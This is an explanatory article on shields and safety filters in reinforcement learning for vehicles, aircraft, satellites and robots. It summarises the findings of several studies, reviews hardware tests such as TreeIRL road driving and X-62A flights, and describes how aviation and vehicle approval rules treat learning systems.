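A shield that is active during training changes the data the controller learns from. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three ways to keep an unsafe action from reaching the machine. Replacement substitutes a safe action, either chosen at random or taken from a backup controller. Projection substitutes the closest safe action, as most safety filters do. Masking lets the controller choose only from safe actions, as a pre-shield does.

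A car between two barriers might be able to steer up to 20 degrees to either side, but only up to 5 degrees safely. Positive angles mean right.

| Method | Network's output is 12° | Network's output is 4° |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement by a backup controller | 0° | 4° |
| Replacement at random | Any angle from −5° to 5° | 4° |
| Projection | 5° | 4° |
| Masking | 3° | 1° |

For continuous commands, Krasowski and colleagues implement masking by shrinking the range of outputs to fit the safe range, so here every angle is divided by four. Their formula requires both ranges to have the same centre, so a car that could safely steer from −5 to 15 degrees could use only −5 to 5.

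The choice of method affects which steering angles the car tries during training. Early on, the network might pick angles evenly between −20 and 20 degrees, so that three quarters of them fall outside the safe range of −5 to 5 degrees. With projection, the car then steers at exactly 5 degrees to one side or the other in 75% of steps and tries the angles in between only in the other 25%. With a backup controller, it steers straight ahead in those unsafe cases. Random replacement and masking both spread the trials evenly over the safe range. But random replacement hurts performance after training, because the car acts randomly whenever the network proposes a slightly unsafe angle.

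Practical limits often determine which method to use. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, which may not exist for choices such as "change lane" and "stop". Masking requires the computer to work out a large part of the safe set at every step. If it can verify only one or two actions in time, the controller has almost nothing to explore. When computing time is very short, a backup controller may be the only option.

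Krasowski and colleagues tested the methods with five learning algorithms in simulation, on a pendulum and a quadrotor that moved in two dimensions. All three methods kept the machine safe, and replacement, the simplest, performed best on average. Both tasks consist of holding a machine steady. Projection might do better in a task such as racing, where the machine must travel along the edge of the safe region.

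### Which action gets the credit

Suppose the network proposes a steering angle of 12 degrees, the shield changes it to 5, and the car earns a reward of 1. The learning algorithm can record this in four ways. The table uses a penalty of 2 for each intervention.

| Method | Recorded angle | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Credit the proposed action | 12° | 1 |
| Credit the proposed action with a penalty | 12° | −1 |
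| Credit the executed action | 5° | 1 |
| Record both | 12° and 5° | −1 and 1 |

Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the executed action, because otherwise the shield breaks the link between an action and its reward. Crediting the executed action keeps the record accurate whether or not the shield is on. However, the algorithm learns nothing about the proposed 12 degrees, so the network may keep proposing it.

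Whether to train on the proposed or the executed action also depends on the learning algorithm. Krasowski and colleagues explain that on-policy algorithms, which learn only from actions chosen by the current policy, should work better with the proposed action. Off-policy algorithms, which can reuse data from other policies, can learn from the executed action without difficulty.

Crediting the proposed action without a penalty is reasonable as long as the shield stays on. In the shielded car, an output of 12 degrees leads to steering at 5 degrees and a reward of 1. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a fixed shield and its surroundings together form another Markov decision process, so algorithms that converge without a shield also converge with one. This may no longer hold if the shield changes during training, as one that learns from data does, because the decision process changes with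 it. If an engineer removes the shield after training, the network still outputs the 12 degrees it was rewarded for, and the car hits the barrier.

A penalty corrects this without a crash, as Phan and colleagues found with their simulated pendulum. The penalty also improved training in Krasowski and colleagues' experiments.

A penalty also teaches the robot to avoid safe actions that the shield blocks. If the wall robot loses points whenever the shield designed for icy floors blocks an acceleration at 7 free cells, it learns to avoid a manoeuvre that is harmless on a dry floor. The robot will keep avoiding that manoeuvre after an engineer installs a more permissive shield, at least until it explores again. Penalties are therefore most useful with a shield that blocks few safe actions.

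### Do controllers come to depend on the shield?

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 controllers to find out how a shield affects learning. The shield, which they call run-time assurance, monitors commands and corrects unsafe ones. They repeated each training setup with ten random seeds and tested every finished controller 100 times, with the shield on and with it off.

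One task was to hold a pendulum upright. In the others, a spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres from another and had to come within 20 metres of it at no more than 0.2 m/s. The shield enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft approached, from about 0.41 m/s at 100 metres to 0.24 m/s at 20 metres. This kept the spacecraft controllable but did not ensure a successful docking, because the spacecraft could obey the limit and still arrive too fast.

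The table shows success rates for controllers trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an on-policy algorithm. The shield simulated a backup controller before each command, much as model predictive shielding does.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with the shield on | Success with it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
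| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that controllers sometimes depend on the shield. In two-dimensional docking, many controllers trained without a penalty could not do the task without the shield. The penalty made this dependence less of a problem but did not eliminate it. In three-dimensional docking, controllers trained with the penalty performed as well without the shield as with it. Dependence varied with the random seed, so one training run that produces an independent controller doesn't guarantee that the next will. Dependence was less common with soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm.

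Shields that switched to a backup controller at the last moment gave better results than filters that made small corrections earlier. This is consistent with Krasowski and colleagues' finding that replacement worked better than projection. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that intervening late gives the controller more freedom to explore, so it collects more varied data. Controllers trained with the filters reached a first success sooner but needed more training to reach a high return.

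The most consistent method trained the controller in simulation without a shield and penalised it for breaking the rules. Combining a shield with a penalty often did even better with PPO, but was less reliable with soft actor-critic. A shield is therefore not necessarily worth using during training if violations do no harm. When violations would do harm, Hamilton and colleagues recommend a shield with a penalty.

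### When a shield speeds up learning

Other researchers report that shields make learning faster. Carr and colleagues illustrate why with a machine that must choose between three regions. Region A is harmless but contains no reward and no way out, region B leads to the goal, and region C may lead to harm. An untrained machine that chooses at random enters region B in only a third of its episodes. If the reward comes only at the goal, the machine may rate A and C as highly as B for a long time, and it may even rate C higher if C has a shorter route to the goal. The shield blocks both A and C, so every episode provides useful experience. With five such choices in a row, an untrained machine without a shield would reach the goal in one episode out of 243.

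This shield prevents harm and also keeps the goal reachable. It therefore blocks region A, where a shield that only prevented harm would let the beginner get stuck. In Carr and colleagues' simulations, which had rare rewards and incomplete sensor information, shielded controllers often learned faster and ended with higher rewards than unshielded ones. Some unshielded controllers still took unsafe actions after training.

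*Learning When to Act* (2026) found that a shield and its penalty together improved performance in tasks without dead ends of this kind. Its controller chooses both a command and how long to wait before the next one, since fewer updates save communication. Without the shield and penalty, the average interval between updates fell from 0.31 to 0.17 seconds for a cart balancing a pole and from 0.28 to 0.22 seconds for a quadrotor. Both machines also strayed further from their targets. The test removed the shield and penalty at the same time, so it can't separate their effects.

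The controller can wait longer between commands partly because it depends on the shield to intervene when necessary. This is an advantage as long as the shield stays on, but the controller can also depend on it too much. When the interval for the pendulum was fixed and the controller learned only the commands, the shield intervened in 81% of steps, and a standard linear controller did most of the balancing. A high success rate with a shield may therefore show little about what the controller has learned, unless the researchers also report how often the shield intervened.

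Whether a shield helps learning or hides dangers from the learner depends mainly on what the learner would have gained from the blocked actions. In Carr and colleagues' example, an unshielded learner would have wasted two thirds of its episodes on routes that a finished controller never needs. Near the edge of the safe region, as in spacecraft docking, the controller has to learn which speeds are too high. It can't learn this from a shield that silently corrects them, but it can if the rejected command is recorded with a penalty.

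Some reported advantages of safe learning methods may also come from unfair comparisons. Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate earlier studies from the original code. In some, the unprotected learner started from a wider range of positions, or had to continue after a crash and learn to recover from situations no real machine would survive. In others, only the safe method had its settings tuned. When Hamilton and colleagues corrected for these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

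## What has been shown on real vehicles and robots?

Tests on real hardware are much shorter than tests in simulation, and someone usually stands by to take over. In some tests the machine explores and improves as it runs, while in others it uses a controller that finished learning beforehand. Tests of the second kind can show that a learned policy works outside the simulator, but they give no evidence that exploration is safe, because the machine doesn't explore.

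### Tree search in Las Vegas traffic

The self-driving company Motional has used tree search to drive cars on public roads. Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe this in *TreeIRL* as the first such demonstration they know of. Earlier tree search for self-driving cars was tested only in simulation, mainly because it was too slow.

The planner uses the search to produce many candidate trajectories instead of a single action. A neural network then picks the trajectory most like human driving. It learned this from 1,360 hours of recorded expert driving through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from a driver's behaviour what reward the driver seems to have been pursuing.

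The planner controls only the car's speed, and the car follows the centre of its lane. Each planning cycle has five steps:

1. A prediction network forecasts the most likely path of each nearby road user over the next 8 seconds.
2. The search runs 400 simulations. At every half-second step it picks one of five values for the jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, between −2 and 2 m/s³.
3. The planner takes 100 trajectories from the finished tree, starting with the most visited branches.
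4. The scoring network picks one of them.
5. A smoothing program adjusts the chosen trajectory to what the car can physically do.

Sixteen steps with five choices each allow about 150 billion sequences, so 400 simulations cover very few of them. The search also assumes that other road users will follow their forecast paths whatever the car does.

The search has no risk limit. It penalizes a simulated collision in proportion to the square of the speed difference, and balances this fixed penalty against comfort and progress. The final choice among the 100 trajectories depends only on the learned score, so a dangerous one could still be chosen if it resembled human driving closely enough.

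Tomov and colleagues first tried to guide the search with a policy network trained by reinforcement learning, much as AlphaZero does. With that network in every part of the search, 400 simulations took 912 milliseconds, but the car needs a new plan at least every 100 milliseconds. Using a simple formula for following the vehicle ahead instead reduced the time to 10 milliseconds. The policy network also drove too cautiously, probably because its input covered only the vehicle directly ahead, so it could not anticipate another car cutting in.

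The team compared TreeIRL with three other planners. One was the tree search without the scoring network. DriveIRL, an older planner, scores trajectories from a fixed set, and DriveIRL-Safe first discards those that seem likely to end in a collision. The table includes only simulated collisions that the car could have avoided by slowing down. The number of takeovers is the mileage divided by the reported miles per takeover.

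| Planner | Collisions in 7,051 simulated scenarios | Collisions in 134 difficult cut-ins | Miles on the road | Safety takeovers | Miles per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search alone | 1% | 31% | 115.8 | 15 | 7.7 |
| DriveIRL | 1% | 34% | 64.3 | 45 | 1.4 |
| DriveIRL-Safe | 1% | 16% | 87.9 | 13 | 6.8 |
| TreeIRL | 1% | 19% | 268.4 | 15 | 17.9 |

The simulations did not predict the road results well. In the large set of scenarios, all four planners had the same collision rate after rounding, and in a more detailed simulator the rates ranged only from 3 to 5%. On the road, DriveIRL needed a takeover more than 12 times as often as TreeIRL. Tomov and colleagues put TreeIRL's safety advantage over DriveIRL at close to two orders of magnitude, but this fits only takeovers to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead. Safety drivers made 25 of these in 64 miles with DriveIRL and none in 268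 miles with TreeIRL.

The safety driver takes over when the car's behaviour seems unsafe, so not every takeover prevents a collision. When the team replayed the takeovers in simulation, a substantial number would not have ended in a crash. The absence of collisions on the road is not evidence that the planner is safe, since the driver was there to prevent them. Four of TreeIRL's 15 takeovers prevented a traffic-light violation. A planner that needs a person to take over every 18 miles, even in a test limited to speed control along a lane, is still far from driving alone.

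Some problems came from the connection between the planner and the rest of the car's software. One program for refining trajectories was slower than the search. Tomov and colleagues suspect that the search ran several more times while this program was still processing a gentle braking command, and that each run planned as if the car had already carried out the previous command. The planned braking would have built up until the car braked hard. With a faster smoothing program, the tree search caused harsh braking once every 9.2 miles instead of once every 5.2.

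All the training took place before the road tests, on recordings and in simulation, so the 536 miles of driving tested the finished planners rather than a method of safe exploration.

### Shields in driving simulators

A shield on a real car has to work with slightly outdated information, because cameras and computers take time to capture and process it. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends classical shields to handle these delays. An action must be safe in every state the machine might be in, as in Carr and colleagues' shield for machines that can't see their full state.

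Suppose the robot in front of the wall is on an icy floor, and its reading is one step old. The reading showed 7 free cells at speed 2. The robot has since moved another step at that speed, so it now has 5 free cells left, or 4 if it slid. Keeping speed 2 for another step requires 5 free cells, so the shield must make the robot brake because it may have slid. With an up-to-date reading of 5 cells, the robot could have kept its speed.

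Cano Córdoba tested these shields in a small grid world and in CARLA, the simulator that Luo and colleagues used for dynamic simplex. The thesis also applies a probabilistic shield to automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself through a car park. The shield uses a Markov decision process to model the car and a pedestrian, and the experiments compare it with automatic emergency braking. Such a shield can in principle slow the car for a pedestrian who might step out, whereas emergency braking acts only once a collision looks likely.

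A shield's protection depends on how accurate its models are, so Cano Córdoba checks the car model separately. But the pedestrians and roads in these tests are also simulated.

### A safety filter on a fighter jet

Machine-learning agents have flown the X-62A (also known as VISTA), a modified F-16 fighter jet, in the Air Combat Evolution programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training for that programme could take years, while another team trained a new type of neural network and had it flying the aircraft within six months. The teams had to keep the task and training method fixed in the build-up to flight. The X-62A also lacked real-world sensors and faced no uncooperative opponents, so these flights covered only part of air combat.

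A safety filter has flown on the same aircraft, but with a human pilot at the controls. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, call it the first use of a control barrier function on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. At each moment, a computer simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees. It then calculates h, the smallest margin to any limit that the aircraft would have along the way, also taking into account whether the turn ends safely. The filter blends the pilot's command with the backup command:

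u = (1 − λ) · u_pilot + λ · u_backup, with λ = exp(−βh) for h ≥ 0.

The designers choose the positive number β. If β is 1, the pilot's command has a weight of 95% at h = 3, 63% at h = 1 and zero at h = 0. This weighting requires no optimisation during flight, and the engineers don't have to work out how h changes with each of the eight variables in their model.

Averaging two commands can produce a bad one, as with blended Simplex controllers. The guarantee holds even then, because the backup has full control at h = 0 and can still keep the aircraft within every limit from there.

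In September 2024, the team carried out 14 tests in five flights at Edwards Air Force Base in California. They set limits on altitude, position and load factor (the acceleration the pilot feels, as a multiple of gravity), and the pilot tried to break them. In one test, the aircraft stayed within its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb above the upper limit and then dive below the lower one.

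The load factor had to stay between 0.2 and 4 g. The filter never commanded more, but the measured load exceeded the limit by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successful, although exceeding the limit is a violation under the strictest definition of safety. The proof doesn't cover this case because their model assumes that the load factor follows the command with a simple delay and never overshoots. Limiting the command would then have been enough, but the real aircraft did overshoot. An engineer could set the commanded limit slightly lower, but would need flight data to know by how much. The model also leaves out wind and treats the aircraft as a single point.

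No part of this system learned before or during the flights. The filter could supervise a learned controller in the same way, since it needs only the proposed command. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a related filter on a simulated X-62A, controlled by a neural network that had learned to keep the aircraft level through reinforcement learning. The filter had to steer the X-62A away from another aircraft.

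### Choosing the next flight-test manoeuvre

Test pilots normally fly a list of manoeuvres that engineers fixed before take-off. In *Real-Time Flight Test Maneuver Selection with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Bostock, Pruitt-Kennett and colleagues (2026) use a tree search to choose the next manoeuvre from the data collected so far in the flight. A Gaussian process predicts the aircraft's pitching moment (the turning force that raises or lowers the nose) at 390 flight conditions and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The search looks for manoeuvres that reduce this uncertainty without using too much fuel.

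The computer chooses among 136 manoeuvres, which differ in speed and in how hard and how quickly the pilot pulls up and pushes over. It plans two manoeuvres ahead, using 680 simulations, and counts each reduction in variance only once. If the variance at some flight condition is 1.0 and the first manoeuvre would remove 0.7, the computer counts at most the remaining 0.3 for the second. After each manoeuvre, it updates the Gaussian process with the recorded data and plans again.

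One pilot flew eight sorties with each method in the flight simulator X-Plane. Each sortie had three fixed manoeuvres and seven chosen by the method. The greedy method also used the Gaussian process but looked only one manoeuvre ahead and ignored fuel.

| Method | Reduction in uncertainty | Fuel used | Reduction per 1,000 lb of fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 0.342 | 753 lb | 0.454 |
| Greedy choice | 0.317 | 929 lb | 0.341 |
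| Fixed list | 0.358 | 1,667 lb | 0.215 |

The tree search gained about a third more information per pound of fuel than the greedy method and about twice as much as the fixed list. The fixed list gained the most information in total, but its lead over the tree search was well within the variation between sorties. Bostock and colleagues argue that information per pound of fuel matters more than the total, because real test flights continue until fuel or time runs out.

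The computer updated its model of the aircraft during each sortie, but no controller changed. The pilot flew every manoeuvre, and the manoeuvres on the list were limited to between −1 g and 4 g. The search itself had no safety limit. On a new aircraft, someone would have to decide which manoeuvres belong on the list, and this is hardest at the flight conditions where the model is most uncertain and a manoeuvre is expected to provide the most information.

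### Learned controllers in orbit

InnoCube is a 4.2 kg German satellite launched in January 2025. It turns by spinning three small wheels, because speeding up a wheel in one direction turns the satellite in the other. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network entirely in simulation to control these wheels. They varied the simulated satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15% and added sensor noise, so that the network would cope with differences between the simulator and the real satellite.

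The network first controlled the satellite on 30 October 2025. It brought the satellite to within 1 degree of the target on all three axes in 114 seconds and kept it there for the remaining 276 seconds of the test. The angles come from the satellite's gyroscopes, which measure rotation but not absolute direction, so this accuracy is relative to the satellite's starting orientation.

A separate program, the Safety Cage, monitored the satellite. If a value exceeded its limit, the program would switch the controller off and send no further commands to the wheels. Operators on the ground would then have to restart the system. The limits included a rotation rate of 20 degrees per second and wheel speeds of 1,500 revolutions per minute on two axes and 700 on the third. Each experiment could last at most 15 minutes.

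If the network fails, this satellite can be left to tumble, because its solar panels still produce enough power. The engineers could therefore test the network without proving it stable or building a backup controller.

The network used in the first test had been trained without a limit on the rotation rate, so it could have triggered the Safety Cage on a large turn. The team trained it further on the ground, with a penalty for rotating faster than 10 degrees per second, and uploaded the new version. In December, this version made six identical turns of 120 degrees in 44 to 96 seconds each, compared with a little under 40 seconds in simulation.

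Part of the difference came from wheel faults that the simulator did not include. The wheels sometimes failed to respond to commands at low speed, and they could take up to 20 seconds to respond after being switched on. Djebko and colleagues left the simulator unchanged to test whether the network could handle these faults anyway. It reached the target once the wheels responded again. This is good evidence that the network tolerates such faults, though mainly in a task where a 20-second delay does no harm.

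A learned controller has also moved a free-flying robot inside the International Space Station. The robot, NASA's Astrobee, is a cube about 30 cm wide that moves using fans. *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the controller was trained in 10,000 simulated environments at once. The task became harder over 22 levels, with more distant targets, larger turns and greater changes in the robot's mass. In simulation, the controller reached its target in 92% of trials, compared with 10% for one trained without these levels. The team then tested it on the ground, where the robot floated on air above a granite table, and finally on the station.

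In simulation, the policy that flew on the station succeeded in 92% of trials, where success meant bringing the robot within 10 cm and 20 degrees of its target. It therefore missed a fairly generous target in about one trial in twelve. The test on the station showed that a policy could transfer to weightlessness without further training, but it did not show that the policy rarely fails.

Other teams have tested spacecraft controllers on the ground. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) combined a learned inspection controller with a shield and used drones in place of spacecraft, again with no further training in the real world. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Satellite Attitude Control* (2025) tested learned controllers on a bench with real flight hardware. It attributes much of the scepticism about using reinforcement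 learning in real systems to the lack of a guarantee that the controller will always be stable.

### Frozen policies and learning on the machine

The table compares the main hardware tests.

| Test | Where the learning took place | Protection and who could intervene | Length of the test | Violations or problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeIRL cars (Tomov and colleagues) | On recorded human driving | Collision penalty in the search, safety driver | 268 miles | 15 safety takeovers |
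| X-62A filter (Singletary and colleagues) | No learning | The filter itself, with a pilot aboard | 14 tests in five flights | Load limit exceeded by fractions of a g |
| InnoCube (Djebko and colleagues) | In simulation, with retraining on the ground | Automatic shutdown, operators on the ground | Up to 15 minutes per experiment | Wheels sometimes ignored commands |
| Astrobee (Stewart and colleagues) | In simulation | Tests on a granite table beforehand | Short moves, such as undocking | Missed the target in 8% of simulated trials |

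None of these machines changed its own controller during the test. Engineers find frozen controllers easier to assess because evidence from one trial still applies to the next, but a frozen controller can't adapt when conditions change.

*Evaluating Robustness and Adaptability in Learning-Based Mission Planning for Active Debris Removal* (Bandyopadhyay and Waxenegger-Wilfing, 2026) measured this disadvantage in simulation. A spacecraft had to visit as many pieces of orbital debris as possible before it ran out of time or fuel. The table shows the average number of pieces visited in 100 missions.

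| Planner | Conditions as in training | Less time | Less fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one mission type | 29.1 | 12.6 | 3.2 |
| Policy trained on varied missions | 28.2 | 14.1 | 8.1 |
| Tree search | 27.1 | 11.9 | 15.0 |

With a third of the usual fuel, the specialised policy visited about a fifth as many pieces as the tree search. Varied training recovered part of the loss. The tree search planned from the current fuel level, so it needed no retraining. However, it took more than four minutes per mission on a laptop, while the policies took less than a second. Four minutes is short in a mission of several days, but a satellite's computer may be far slower than a laptop. The computer on the InnoCube satellite runs at 40 MHz and takes 38 milliseconds for a single pass through its small network.

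Learning on the machine itself has mostly involved smaller machines or close supervision. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause used SafeOpt to tune a quadrotor's controller from its own flights, but the method adjusted only a few parameters. In 2018, the British company Wayve had a car learn to follow a lane from scratch on a short stretch of road. The car was rewarded for the distance it covered before the safety driver took over, so it learned where the limit was from the driver's interventions.

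Legged robots can learn more freely, since a fall usually does less harm than a car crash. In 2022, Tsung-Yen Yang and colleagues at Google let a four-legged robot practise new gaits, with a recovery policy that took over when a fall seemed likely. They reported fewer than five falls in 115 minutes of practice. The recovery policy reduced falls but did not rule them out, so this kind of protection is better suited to a robot that can get up again than to a car among pedestrians.

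### Learning after approval

Authorities approve aircraft and road vehicles on the assumption that the product will stay as it was when they assessed it. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance on machine learning that covers only models frozen after approval. The same year, the US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap that distinguishes learned systems, which no longer change, from learning systems, which change in service. Neither document legally bans learning in flight, but a manufacturer could not use the European guidance to show that an aircraft that keeps learning in flight is safe.

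Many countries apply United Nations regulations under which an authority approves each type of car before sale. UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to assess whether a software update affects an approved system, and to go back to the authority if it does. A car that changed its own driving network between trips would bypass this step, so unrestricted learning on board is hard to reconcile with the regulation. In the United States, manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves the software before sale. Manufacturers must still recall vehicles with a safety defect, including a defect caused by the car's own learning.

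These approval systems allow a slower form of learning, in which a manufacturer collects data from vehicles in service, retrains the controller off the vehicle, tests it and releases it as an update. The InnoCube team did much the same when it retrained its network on the ground between the October and December tests.
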